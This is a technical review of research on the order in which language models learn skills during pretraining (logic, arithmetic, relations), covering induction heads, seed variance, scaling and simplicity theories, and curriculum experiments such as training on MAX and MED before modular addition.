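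Li and colleagues define memorized text very broadly. They chose the loss threshold $\varepsilon$ separately for each subject so that 20 to 25 percent of the sampled text would count as memorized before the last checkpoint. In one check they set it as high as 2.0, a loss at which the model gives the right token a typical probability of only $e^{-2}$, or about 14 percent. As they acknowledge, text can also count as memorized before the model has trained on it. So some of what they call memorization is what earlier grokking studies would have called generalization.

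The tests have problems of their own:

- None of the four subjects is logic, and the mathematics benchmark tests mathematical reasoning, not simple sums.
- Before testing, Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions. For mathematics they used mathematical problems, and for commonsense questions they used general instructions. The scores partly show how much a checkpoint could gain from this extra training.
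- They focused on questions that the model answered consistently by the end of pretraining, which leaves out skills that it never learned or kept losing.
- OLMoE trained on about 5.1 trillion tokens, so the checkpoints are roughly 500 billion tokens apart.

The delay is also less striking than in modular addition, where the training and test curves measure the same task. Here, one curve is the loss on some web pages and the other is accuracy on a set of questions, so they could easily level off at different times without any switch from memorizing to generalizing.

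Li and colleagues offer evidence from inside the model. After the loss on a group of texts had levelled off, the model routed related texts through its experts in increasingly similar ways, and this similarity correlated closely with benchmark accuracy. But the correlations rest on at most ten checkpoints, and many things that change steadily during training would correlate with a steadily rising score.

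### Induction heads

The best-documented sudden change in language model pretraining is a drop in the training loss itself, which Baherwani and colleagues call abrupt learning. This differs from grokking, in which the improvement comes after the training loss has settled.

The standard example of a sudden transition is the formation of induction heads. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. If a text contains "Mr Dursley" and later "Mr", an induction head raises the probability that the model predicts "Dursley" next. Catherine Olsson and colleagues linked the formation of these heads to an abrupt improvement in the model's ability to learn from examples in a prompt.

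*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) re-examined this in three models with about 1 billion active parameters. It also tracked attention sinks, heads that attend mostly to the first token, whatever it is. The table shows the number of training tokens at the first checkpoint that met each criterion.

| Model | At least three induction heads | Previous checkpoint tested | At least half of all heads are attention sinks |
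|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 billion | 1 billion | 300 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 23 billion | 10 billion | 264 billion |
| OLMoE | 20 billion | None | 419 billion |

Induction heads therefore form early, in the first 2 percent or so of training. It is harder to tell from these checkpoints whether they form suddenly, because OLMoE already had them at its first public checkpoint and this comparison has no Pythia 1B checkpoints between 1 and 6 billion tokens. The sharpest jump was in OLMo 1B, where the share of heads that were attention sinks rose from 7 to 70 percent between 117 and 264 billion tokens. No obvious new skill came with it, so a large internal jump need not mean that the model has gained a new ability.

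The heads responsible for induction also changed. Of all the heads in the early or final set, only about a third were in both. In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads had almost completely stopped performing induction by the end of training, while other heads had started. A model that passes a copying test at both 20 billion and 5 trillion tokens may be using largely different components each time, which the test would not show.

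### Progress that the test does not show

Like Nanda and colleagues' work on modular addition, several experiments found internal progress before any improvement in performance. In Pythia 1B, Xu measured how varied the output was from one attention head that later became an induction head. This variety rose roughly tenfold by about 0.5 billion training tokens, but the head did not attend strongly to the right token until 6 billion.

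The clearest arithmetic example is in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025). Naidu, Wang and colleagues trained transformers on ten tasks, showing them each example at most once, so there was nothing to memorize and grokking in the strict sense could not occur. In six tasks, including binary addition, multiplication and graph search, the loss hardly improved over a wide range of compute budgets and then fell quickly.

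During the flat period of binary addition, when the network's answers were still poor, Naidu and colleagues could already read some of the carries from its activations with a simple classifier. Removing the carry information from a trained network for 16-bit addition raised its loss from almost zero to 0.03, while removing a random direction had practically no effect. The carry information therefore matters, but at a loss of 0.03 the network still typically gives the right bit a probability of 97 percent. Because this test used a trained network, it also doesn't show what role the carries played during the flat period.

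These plateaus appeared in both arithmetic and relational tasks, and whether they appeared depended on the length of the problem. In the task of finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum, lists of eight numbers produced no plateau, but longer lists did. A sudden jump on long sums and a gradual rise on short chains of relations would therefore be weak evidence of a difference between the two families.

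A smooth curve can conceal jumps as well. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split up each change in loss instead of averaging it. For an example $x$, the change from one checkpoint to the next is approximately

$$\Delta L(x) \approx \sum_b \langle b, \nabla L(x)\rangle\,\langle b, \Delta\theta\rangle$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights and each $b$ is a direction in which the weights can move. Every term gives the part of the improvement that comes from movement in one direction. (The full method adds a correction for curvature.) The researchers then grouped examples that improved at the same time in the same direction.

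The study tested this method on a small transformer learning three-digit addition. Grouping the answers' digits by their ordinary loss curves mostly sorted them by position, such as hundreds or tens, and digits that required a carry made up at most 51 percent of any group. Splitting the loss by direction produced one group in which 97 percent of the digits required a carry. Carrying had apparently improved in a separate burst that the overall loss did not show. The method also found bursts for certain grammatical constructions in a 40-million-parameter model of English.

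The 97 percent figure comes from the best of many groups, and Kangaslahti and colleagues tested only small models with very closely spaced checkpoints. Still, accuracy may rise gradually even when the model learns in sudden steps, or rise suddenly after gradual preparation. The curve's shape also depends partly on how the test is scored, as the dispute over metrics shows. In either case, a test score can move well after the model began to learn.

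### Sudden skills at random times

If models acquire skills suddenly, chance may affect when they do. Baherwani and colleagues examined this in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten runs per size that differed only in seed. They tested four simple skills: repeating a long string, completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and naming the recipient of a gift.

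The same skill appeared at very different points in different runs. Some runs of the smallest models never learned to repeat the string, while all ten runs learned it at 160 and 410 million parameters. Larger models learned earlier on average, but the timing still varied. Even naming the recipient, which counts here as an easy relational task, was often missing from most runs at about the size of the smallest GPT-2.

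The main change at the onset was in the model's attention patterns. In a sentence about John and Mary that should end with "Mary", one head attended strongly to "John" before the onset and mostly to "Mary" afterwards. Copying the patterns of 16 such heads into the previous checkpoint recovered most of the skill, so the earlier model could evidently use the right information once its heads attended to it.

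A further experiment used parity, which is as much a logical task as an arithmetic one. A small transformer received 16 random bits and had to output 16 more, each of which depended on whether three particular input bits contained an odd number of 1s. Normally the loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped in jumps, one output bit at a time. When the researchers pushed the network's attention towards the right inputs, it learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once, so the difficulty lay in finding the three bits rather than in computing their parity.

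With 32 input bits instead of 16, the network almost always failed to learn within 10,000 steps, except when each output depended on a single bit or on all of them. A longer prompt can therefore delay a skill without making the reasoning harder. If a test presents logic in one short line, such as "A and B", but puts its sums into word problems, a model may succeed at arithmetic later than logic simply because the relevant numbers are harder to find.

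The parity experiment also shows that learning order can be arbitrary. All 16 outputs were equally difficult by design, yet the network learned them in a definite sequence in each run, and that sequence changed with the seed. Someone who saw only one run might have looked for a reason why the network learned the seventh bit before the third.

Skills that differ in difficulty should have a more stable order, but random onsets can still reverse it. Suppose that negation appears at 40 billion tokens on average and one-digit addition at 60 billion, and that both onsets vary independently from run to run with a standard deviation of 20 billion. If the variation follows a bell curve, the probability that addition comes first in a given run is

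$$P(t_{\text{addition}} < t_{\text{negation}}) = \Phi\left(\frac{40-60}{\sqrt{20^2+20^2}}\right) \approx 0.24$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. One run in four would show the wrong order. Ten runs would be much more informative. If neither skill had a real tendency to come first, at least nine of the ten would agree on an order only about 2 percent of the time.

The spread for logic and arithmetic could be smaller than this. Baherwani and colleagues mostly tested single prompts, and different prompts for the same skill had different onsets, so an average over hundreds of questions should vary less. Across the same Pythia seeds, van der Wal and colleagues found largely similar learning curves on broad benchmarks. It is also unknown whether onsets vary as much in models above 1 billion parameters or for more advanced skills. The seed could easily explain a gap of 20 billion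 tokens in a single run, but probably not a gap of trillions, such as the one between naming a recipient and two-digit addition in OLMo 2 1B.

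## Why skills might appear in a fixed order

Models from different developers learn many skills in a similar order, probably because of something their training runs share. The four main candidates are how useful a skill is for predicting text, how simple it is, which other skills it builds on, and how hard it is to find the relevant words in the prompt.

### The most useful skills first

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, wanted to explain why loss falls smoothly as models grow, even though single abilities can appear suddenly. Their model makes three assumptions:

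1. What a network has to learn comes in separate pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a method such as addition, and the network either has it or doesn't.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first.
3. The frequencies with which text calls on the quanta follow a power law.

With the quanta in order from most to least used, the $k$-th one helps to predict a randomly chosen token with probability

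$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount when it is used, the avoidable loss that remains after $n$ quanta is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. Many small jumps then add up to a smooth curve. If the time needed to learn a quantum is proportional to $1/p_k$, the $n$-th takes $n^{\alpha+1}$ times as long as the first. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the hundredth takes about 630 times as long.

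Real skills also differ in how much they help each time. The usefulness of a skill is then its frequency of use multiplied by its gain per use, as in this invented example:

| | Negation | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens it helps to predict | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Probability of the right token without the skill | 41% | 5% |
| Probability with the skill | 50% | Almost 100% |
| Reduction in loss per use | 0.2 | 3.0 |
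| Reduction in average loss | 0.000020 | 0.000015 |

Addition helps 15 times as much as negation per use, but text uses negation 20 times as often, so models learn negation first. If learning time is inversely proportional to overall usefulness and negation takes 60 billion tokens to learn, addition takes 80 billion. With twice as many sums in the text, addition would take only 40 billion and come first, so on this explanation the order depends on the data.

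Ordinary web text contains "not", "and" and "if" far more often than sums. This suggests that simple logic comes first, but only if these words often require the model to apply a logical rule. After "it is not", a model can usually guess the next word from familiar phrases without working out whether anything is true.

Addition may not be a single quantum either. Nikankin and colleagues found that language models add with many partial rules. If 20 such rules each covered a separate twentieth of all sums, each would be a twentieth as useful as the full ability to add. The model would then learn the rules late and one by one, which fits the gradual improvement in Pythia.

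The main weakness of the quantization model is that it treats all quanta as equally hard to learn. Michaud and colleagues tested the model by training a small network on 500 subtasks, each of which was to compute the parity of a different set of three bits out of 100. The network learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. But the subtasks were equally difficult by design, so the experiment can't show whether a network would learn a rare, easy skill before a common, hard one.

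The evidence from language models is less clear. When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes, loss on some tokens fell at one size, but loss on most tokens fell at several. This suggests that predicting a typical token depends on several quanta. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model also usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training steps.

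### Simple functions first

Neural networks often learn simple functions before complex ones, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. If logic is simpler than arithmetic, a model should learn it earlier, even if predicting the training text requires both equally often.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, propose a mechanism. They count a function as simple if a network can compute it with few units, which are neurons in an ordinary layer and heads in an attention layer. Training then goes through a repeating cycle:

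1. The weights start near zero, so no unit contributes much.
2. One unit, or one pattern that many units share, grows much faster than the rest. The network behaves as if it had a single unit.
3. The network becomes about as good as a single unit allows, and the loss levels off. It is now near a saddle, a point where the loss surface is flat, as at the top of a mountain pass, but from which a way down still exists.
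4. A second unit or pattern slowly grows until the loss drops again, and the cycle continues with two.

In a simplified attention layer, a small head start is enough to separate the units. Growth there resembles the equation $dv/dt = v^2$, whose solution is

$$v(t) = \frac{1}{1/v(0) - t}$$

If two heads start at 0.010 and 0.008, the first value is 25 percent larger than the second. By time 99, the first has reached 1 and the second only 0.038, so the first is about 26 times as large.

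In linear networks, the data cause the separation instead, because the network learns the strongest relationship between inputs and outputs fastest. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes an attention model that also always learns the most prominent remaining feature next. If "easiest" means "most prominent in the data", the simplicity explanation becomes similar to the usefulness explanation.

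Zhang and colleagues analysed the full cycle only in two-layer networks, although deeper ones showed similar stages in simulations. Larger starting weights shorten the plateaus, so the stages are not inevitable.

### Word statistics come before most skills

Language models do begin with something simple. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including two types of model that are not transformers. They tested how well three quantities could predict the probability $p$ that a checkpoint gave to a word:

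$$\log p \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log p_1 + \beta_5 \log p_5 + \beta_s s$$

Here $p_1$ is the word's overall frequency, $p_5$ is its probability given the four words before it, and $s$ is its similarity in meaning to the context. The test sentences did not appear in the training data.

Early in training, the weight on frequency rose sharply, and at its peak the formula explained 86 to 98 percent of the variation, depending on the model. The weight on frequency then fell while the weight on five-word sequences rose, and then both levelled off. After roughly the first hundred steps, the formula always explained at least half of the variation. The phases came in the same order in every model, though their timing differed.

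Michaelov and colleagues note that benchmark scores mostly rise after the models have learned the five-word sequences, and they ask whether this stage is necessary. Even if it is, that would not mean models learn logic before arithmetic. "2 + 2 = 4" is a sequence of five symbols, so a model could complete it at this stage without adding. It could not answer "A is true. B is false. Is 'A and B' true?" the same way, because the last few words are the same whatever the truth values. Word statistics could therefore let a model complete a few common sums before it can answer the simplest logic questions, while real competence in either comes later.

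### Is addition simpler than "and"?

Counting units gives a surprising answer. A common type of neuron outputs its input $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise, written $[z]_+$. Suppose that the network receives positive numbers as quantities, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The smallest networks of this type are then:

| Task | Family | Network | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add $a$ and $b$ | Arithmetic | $[a+b]_+$ | 1 |
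| "A and B" | Logical | $[A+B-1]_+$ | 1 |
| Exactly one of A and B | Logical | $[A+B]_+ - 2[A+B-1]_+$ | 2 |
| Larger of $a$ and $b$ | Relational | $[b]_+ + [a-b]_+$ | 2 |

By this measure, addition is as simple as logical "and", and both are simpler than finding the larger of two numbers. But a language model receives numbers as tokens, which don't initially show that 5 is more than 4. The model has to learn a useful representation of numbers before any of these networks would help, and a different representation could change the ranking.

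Other definitions of simplicity exist. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) mentions two: how likely randomly chosen weights are to produce a function, and how strongly an infinitely wide network favours it. A third is the length of the shortest program that computes the function. A function that is simple by one of these definitions can still be hard for a network to learn. A very short program can compute parity, yet *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes parity as a standard hard case for gradient-based learning.

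The most serious problem for the simplicity explanation is that, without a measure of simplicity fixed in advance, one can always describe whatever a model learned first as the simplest. Predicting that logic comes first requires a measure that ranks the logical tasks in a test as simpler than the arithmetic ones, and evidence that language models first learn the tasks it ranks as simpler.

### Composite skills wait for their parts

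Some skills contain others. To calculate (3 + 4) × 2, a model that works step by step needs both addition and multiplication. If it gets each step right 70 percent of the time, and errors in the two steps are independent, it gets both right with probability

$$0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$$

If a task has two parts and a model gets each right 70 percent of the time, with independent errors, it gets both right 49 percent of the time. Each part then passes a 50 percent threshold, but the full task does not. If the errors are not independent, accuracy on the full task can range from 40 percent, when they never coincide, to 70 percent, when they always do. A model can also get every part right and still fail the task, because it must connect them. The transformers that Wang and colleagues trained had learned both facts in some pairs but could not chain them.

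If the argument is right, models should learn single sums before chains of sums, and single connectives before nested ones. It gives a reason to expect logic before arithmetic only if arithmetic is partly made up of logical steps. A word problem may require the model to work out a relation, such as who gave apples to whom, but computing 5 + 3 has no obvious step that uses "and" or "if".

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) work out how quickly a model should learn combinations of skills after it learns the individual skills. They assume that every piece of text requires a few skills chosen at random. They define competence at a skill as the share of questions a model answers correctly about texts that require it, and competence at a pair of skills as the same share for texts that require both.

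They combine this with an empirical law that scaling up a model and its data tenfold roughly halves the avoidable loss. Their theorem then guarantees about the same competence at pairs of skills as it did at single skills before scaling. Another tenfold increase extends this to groups of four, and a third to groups of eight. With 10,000 skills, there are about $10^{32}$ ordered groups of eight, so even 10 trillion tokens of text could contain only a tiny share of them. A model must therefore handle many combinations it never saw in training.

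The theory describes what happens as models and datasets grow, so applying it to the order within a single run requires another assumption. It also predicts that more frequent skills emerge sooner, which makes the order depend on the data. Arora and Goyal acknowledge that they cannot predict how fast the loss falls on a particular kind of text, such as mathematical reasoning. Since the loss may fall at different rates on everyday prose and mathematics, the theory doesn't settle whether logic or arithmetic comes first.

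*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) represents skills as a network with random links and derives a lower bound on the probability that a model can combine several of them. If a share $\gamma$ of the skills belongs to the largest connected group, the bound for $m$ skills is $\gamma^m$. In a large random network where each skill has two links on average, $\gamma$ is about 0.80, and the bound for five skills is 32 percent. With three links, it is 74 percent. A modest increase in links can therefore cause a large jump in performance on complex tasks.

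### Which skills speed up others?

A list of a task's apparent parts may not match what helps a model learn it. Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, instead define links between skills by experiment. Skill $i$ has a link to skill $j$ if

$$N_j(\text{half } i, \text{half } j) \leq N_j(\text{only } j)$$

where $N_j$ is the total amount of training data the model needs to learn $j$. A link therefore means that replacing half of the practice on $j$ with practice on $i$ does no harm.

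One test used chains of true-or-false variables, in which each variable equals the previous one or its opposite. A model with 125 million parameters needed 35.9 percent fewer training steps to learn to find the third variable when it trained equally on the first, second and third variables than when it trained on the third alone. A third of the examples in the mixed training were about the third variable, so the model needed about 21 percent as many of those examples as it did when training on the third variable alone.

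In three-digit addition, practice on the tens digit helped the model with the units digit, reducing the number of steps it needed by 32 percent. The units digit of a sum doesn't depend on the tens digits, so breaking the task into its parts would not reveal this link. The result fits the evidence from *Shattered Compositionality* that transformers can learn the higher digits first.

Chen and colleagues also looked for links between broader groups of tasks or texts. They found 97.4 percent of the possible links among the instruction types in one dataset, meaning almost every type helped every other, but only 3.9 percent among the sources in a collection of legal texts. Neither result gives a useful order. "Logic" and "arithmetic" are also broad labels, and perhaps only some tasks in one family are linked to some in the other.

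### Filling in the gaps in a language

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on an invented language in which grammar and meaning restricted which words could occur together. The models learned grammar after about 100 steps. At about 1,000 steps, they suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects belonged together. At roughly 10,000 steps, they began to make steady progress on learning which descriptions suited which things. They improved at narrower tasks, such as unscrambling sentences, shortly after learning the structures those tasks required.

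The researchers compare the last of these stages to percolation, the point at which scattered links join up into one large network. Suppose that a model has read that men walk, that lawyers walk and that men can be stoic. The links lawyer–walk–man–stoic allow it to infer that lawyers can be stoic too. With few known pairs, most words belong to small, separate groups, and such inferences are rare. With $E$ things and $K$ properties, a large connected group forms at around

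$$\sqrt{E \times K}$$

known pairs. Quadrupling the number of properties should therefore double the training needed, and the models' progress on descriptions matched this. For unscrambling descriptive sentences, however, the same change multiplied the training needed by about eight, and Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for that.

The experiment shows that a model can learn a general structure before the narrower tasks that use it, and that the number of possible combinations affects the timing. It doesn't show that models learn relations before arithmetic, since the language contained no arithmetic.

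Ordinary models also sometimes pass a composite task before they pass one or both of its parts, as Liu and colleagues found. A model may therefore learn a composite task in a way that doesn't use the parts as people define them.

### Finding the relevant words

The last explanation is that some skills come late because the model struggles to find the information it needs. The evidence comes from Baherwani and colleagues, who could bring a skill forward by giving an earlier checkpoint the attention patterns of a later one. The number of possible patterns gives a rough idea of the difficulty. There are

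$$\binom{10}{2} = 45 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \binom{100}{2} = 4{,}950$$

ways to choose two relevant tokens from 10 and from 100. Training doesn't try these one by one, but a longer prompt still leaves more wrong places to attend to. In one synthetic task, a longer context changed learning from smooth to abrupt even though the rules for each calculation stayed equally simple.

This explanation predicts that a model learns to answer "47 + 38 =" before a syllogism whose premises are several sentences apart, so arithmetic comes before logic. If the logic question is short and the arithmetic is a long word problem, it predicts that logic comes first. It therefore predicts the order of individual prompts more directly than the order of families of skills.

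Finding the numbers may also be the easy part of arithmetic, since only a few attention heads were needed to do it in the Llama model that Nikankin and colleagues studied. If a model can already find 47 and 38 but lacks the rules for adding them, better attention won't help it add them.

### What the four explanations predict

The explanations mostly agree within a family of tasks, but not between families.

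| Explanation | Why 5 + 3 should come before (3 + 4) × 2 | What decides between "A and B" and 5 + 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Text probably contains more single sums than chains | How often text calls on each skill, and how much it helps |
| Simplicity | One calculation probably needs fewer units than two | How the model represents numbers and truth values |
| Composition | Addition is one of the steps in the chain | Nothing, unless one skill is part of the other |
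| Attention | The model has fewer numbers to find | The length and wording of the prompts |

None of the four explanations predicts an order for whole families of skills without a further assumption about the data, the representation, the parts or the prompts. All four are compatible with the order Liu and colleagues reported, in which single logical operations came before multistep arithmetic, so that order does little to help us choose between them.

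If usefulness determines the order in which a model learns skills, a model trained on text with enough worked sums should learn arithmetic first. Logic would be a prerequisite for arithmetic only if models build new skills out of earlier ones, and then only for arithmetic tasks that use logic.

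## Training experiments that alter the order

Suppose every language model learned negation at about 50 billion tokens and addition at about 100 billion. Examining more checkpoints would not show whether negation helped the models learn addition or was simply easier, because the order would be the same either way. To find out, researchers have to change which skill a model learns first, or remove one skill from its training, and see what happens to the other.

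### Earlier or prerequisite?

The most direct experiment is to train a model without the earlier skill. In the invented case above, researchers would remove negation from the training text and again measure when the model learns addition.

| Onset of addition without negation | Role of negation |
|---|---|
| Still 100 billion tokens | It only came earlier |
| 180 billion tokens | It sped up the learning of addition |
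| Never | This model needed it, given this training text |

It is hard to remove a single skill, such as negation, from ordinary text. Text without "not" is unusual, so a model trained on it might also fail to learn things other than negation, and replacing the removed text with sums would give the model extra practice at addition. Most experiments therefore use small models and artificial tasks. *Shattered Compositionality* disrupted one part of addition by randomizing the thousands digit in the training answers, and the models failed to learn the lower digits.

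Researchers can also train a model on one skill first and then on the other. If the model learns the second skill sooner than usual, the first one helped, but it may not have been necessary, since some other preparation could have worked as well. Adding more text about a skill, as Chan and colleagues did with country comparisons, can make a model learn that skill earlier, but it doesn't show whether the skill helps the model learn any other.

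### Maximum, median and addition

The clearest evidence that an ordering task can help with arithmetic comes from Both, Hoover and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models, Smarter Learning*. They trained small transformers on ListOps, a set of nested operations on lists of numbers, which they extended with further operations. The arithmetic operations are modular. With the numbers 0 to 9, the list 2, 6, 4 gives these results:

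| Operation | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MAX | Largest number | 6 |
| MED | Median | 4 |
| ADD | Sum, modulo 10 | 2 |
| PROD | Product, modulo 10 | 8 |
| NADD | Alternately add and subtract, modulo 10 | 0 |

MAX and MED are relational tasks in the sense used here, and the other three are arithmetic. Every number is a single token, so the model has to learn the order of the numbers from the problems. The model writes out its steps, turning ADD(9, ADD(3, 4)) into ADD(9, 7) and then 6. Every test problem contains a sequence of three numbers that never occurred in training.

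Both and colleagues mainly measured how large a model has to be to learn each task. MAX needed the smallest models, MED somewhat larger ones, and ADD about ten times as many parameters as MAX. They also tracked the order in which a model learned the tasks during training, using numbers from 0 to 25. A model trained on all three tasks learned MAX first, then MED, then ADD. The vectors representing the numbers became organized, with odd and even numbers separating, before accuracy on ADD rose. This model needed about half as many steps to learn ADD as one trained on ADD alone, whose number vectors showed no such structure.

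These results show only the order of learning, and the organized vectors might have come first without helping the model learn ADD. To test whether they helped, Both and colleagues took a model too small to learn ADD by itself, trained it on MAX and MED until it was proficient, and then gradually replaced those problems with ADD. The model learned ADD as soon as the new problems appeared. The smallest models that succeeded this way had about 7,000 parameters, not counting the number vectors, and were seven times smaller than those that could learn ADD alone.

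As the MAX and MED problems disappeared from training, the model lost the ability to solve them but kept the organized number vectors it had developed by learning them. These vectors let it add even though it could no longer find a maximum.

A larger amount of training data does not explain the benefit. In a separate experiment, some models trained on 900 additions and others on 300 additions, 300 maxima and 300 medians. Mixed-task models a tenth of the size of the addition-only models got 50 percent of new additions right, compared with about 80 percent for the addition-only models, but they trained on only a third as many additions.

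### Addition with a shuffled table

Practice at MAX and MED might help with any task that uses the same symbols. To test this, Both and colleagues shuffled the results in the addition table, so that 3 + 4 might equal 19 and 3 + 5 might equal 2. They kept the table symmetric, so 4 + 3 still gave the same result as 3 + 4. A model can memorize such a table, but knowing the order of the numbers doesn't help it do so.

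Joint training with MAX and MED now made things worse. Both and colleagues give two figures for the mixed model's accuracy on the shuffled sums: about 20 percent in the captions of their plots and 60 percent in the main text. The lower figure seems more likely, because the appendix also reports that the mixed models never exceeded 80 percent over all three tasks. If each task made up a third of the test and the model got every MAX and MED problem right, its overall accuracy would be

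$$\frac{100 + 100 + 20}{3} \approx 73\% \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{100 + 100 + 60}{3} \approx 87\%$$

This is only a rough check, because some problems combine several operations. With either figure, MAX and MED helped with real addition and hindered shuffled addition, so the benefit depends on the structure of numbers.

Surprisingly, models trained on a single task learned the control's shuffled table slightly more easily than real addition. A small model trained only on addition apparently makes little use of the order of numbers, and may treat the sums as an arbitrary list.

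### Does the help have to come from an order relation?

Other tasks helped with addition too, and one of them was multiplication.

| Task trained together with ADD | Size of model needed for ADD |
|---|---|
| PROD, when the modulus is not prime | 3.6 times smaller on average |
| PROD, when the modulus is prime | No benefit |
| NADD | No benefit |

The modulus matters because of remainders. If $d$ divides the modulus $n$, the remainder of a result depends only on the remainders of the inputs:

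$$(ab \bmod n) \bmod d = \big((a \bmod d)(b \bmod d)\big) \bmod d$$

Modulo 10, for example, an even number times anything is even, so a model can improve at PROD by learning which numbers are even. A similar rule holds for addition, so the model can reuse what it learned. A prime modulus has no such rules because its only divisors are 1 and itself. In the trained models, the number vectors clustered by the divisors of the modulus when it was composite, but not when it was prime.

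NADD is more like ADD than PROD is, yet it did not help. Combining tasks could even make learning harder. With a prime modulus, PROD needed a larger model when training also included MAX and ADD than when it was trained alone. Combining tasks seems to help only when an easier task teaches the model something about numbers that it can use in the harder one. The easier task can be relational, like MAX, or arithmetic, like PROD. Larger models can learn ADD without either.

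The experiment has further limits as evidence about relations and arithmetic. The task was modular addition rather than ordinary addition, and the model had no digits to carry. The models were tiny, with at most about 1.6 million parameters, and most applied a single layer four times instead of stacking different layers. Models with ordinary stacked layers showed a similar pattern, though their number vectors were less clearly organized. Language models also learn a good deal about numbers from prose, as *Convergent Evolution* found, so they may need less practice comparing numbers.

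MAX is also easier to guess. For three random numbers from 0 to 25, always answering 25 is right 11 percent of the time, while any fixed answer to ADD is right 4 percent of the time. A model that always gives the larger of the first two numbers gets two thirds of the maxima right. Such guesses and shortcuts could make MAX appear to be learned earlier than it is, but they cannot explain the result of training on MAX and MED first, because that experiment compares two models' scores on the same additions.

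### Which abstract tasks help with addition?

If learning relations or rules prepared a model for arithmetic in general, many abstract tasks should help with addition. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested several such tasks in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences generated by a simple rule, then on another task, such as adding two five-digit numbers. They also used reversed addition, which had ten-digit numbers and put the units first.

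The table shows average accuracy over ten runs. For addition it is the share of correct digits, not of correct sums.

| First training task | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 76% | 83% |
| Nested brackets, 16 kinds | 88% | 84% | 96% |
| Nested brackets, 8 kinds | 53% | 49% | 99% |
| Nested brackets, 4 kinds | 53% | 36% | 56% |
| Brackets that may cross, 16 kinds | 71% | 87% | 71% |
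| Cellular automaton | 70% | 91% | 77% |
| Adding to and removing from a stack | 62% | 35% | 21% |
| Copying | 55% | 43% | 20% |
| Removing duplicates | 53% | 45% | 94% |

Matching brackets is a loosely relational task, because the model must pair each closing bracket with its opening one. Training on 16 kinds of bracket helped a great deal with addition, but training on 4 or 8 kinds did not help and may have done slight harm. The task family alone therefore does not predict the effect, and Shinnick and colleagues acknowledge that they have no basic explanation for why particular tasks help.

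The cellular automaton is the closest of these tasks to logic. It is a row of cells that are on or off, and each cell's next state depends on its own state $q$ and those of its left and right neighbours, $p$ and $r$. The rule they used, number 110, is equivalent to the formula

$$q_{\text{next}} = (q \vee r) \wedge \neg(p \wedge q \wedge r)$$

A model that predicts the next row therefore has to apply a simple Boolean rule to every cell. This training raised accuracy on addition by about ten points, a clear difference over ten runs. The 15-point gain on reversed addition is less certain because the runs varied widely. These results are some evidence that practice with a logical rule can help a small transformer add. But training on brackets helped more, and applying one fixed formula is very different from judging what follows from a set of premises.

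Shinnick and colleagues also tested whether the first stage helped only by changing the typical size of the model's weights, which can by itself make later learning easier. After the first stage, they shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys any structure. The benefit for addition almost disappeared, with accuracy falling from 88 to 61 percent. For sorting, accuracy fell only from 99 to 94 percent, well above the 83 percent without a first stage, so much of that benefit may have come from the sizes of the weights.

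Logic and arithmetic could still be related even if training a model on logic first did not make it better at arithmetic. A model that had first learned to remove duplicates reached only 53 percent on addition. When the researchers kept only its attention layers and reset everything else, it reached 81 percent. The first task had taught the model something useful for addition, but the other layers had interfered.

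*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. After a short first stage of training on abstract sequences, models reached the same loss with 55 percent of the usual amount of ordinary training data for web text, 67 percent for code and 86 percent for informal mathematics. The smaller saving for mathematics would be surprising if learning abstract structure mainly prepared models for calculation, although loss is a poor measure of arithmetic skill.

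### Teaching logic before anything else

*LIME* (Wu, Rabe and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to give a model practice in reasoning before training it on mathematics. Its three tasks are named after the philosopher Charles Peirce's three kinds of reasoning: deduction, abduction and induction. Each example has a rule such as A\*A+B=C, a list of replacements (A becomes a, B becomes b, C becomes d+e), and the result, a\*a+b=d+e. The model produces the result in the deduction task, the replacements in the abduction task, and the rule in the induction task.

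Two hours of this training on one graphics processor raised accuracy on IsarStep, a test of filling in missing steps in formal proofs, from 20.4 to 26.9 percent. On a similar test for the proof checker Lean, accuracy rose from 15.5 to 29.8 percent. These gains are substantial for so little training, but they are limited evidence on whether logic helps arithmetic, because the model learned to substitute strings of symbols without judging whether anything was true, and the tests involved proofs with hardly any calculation.

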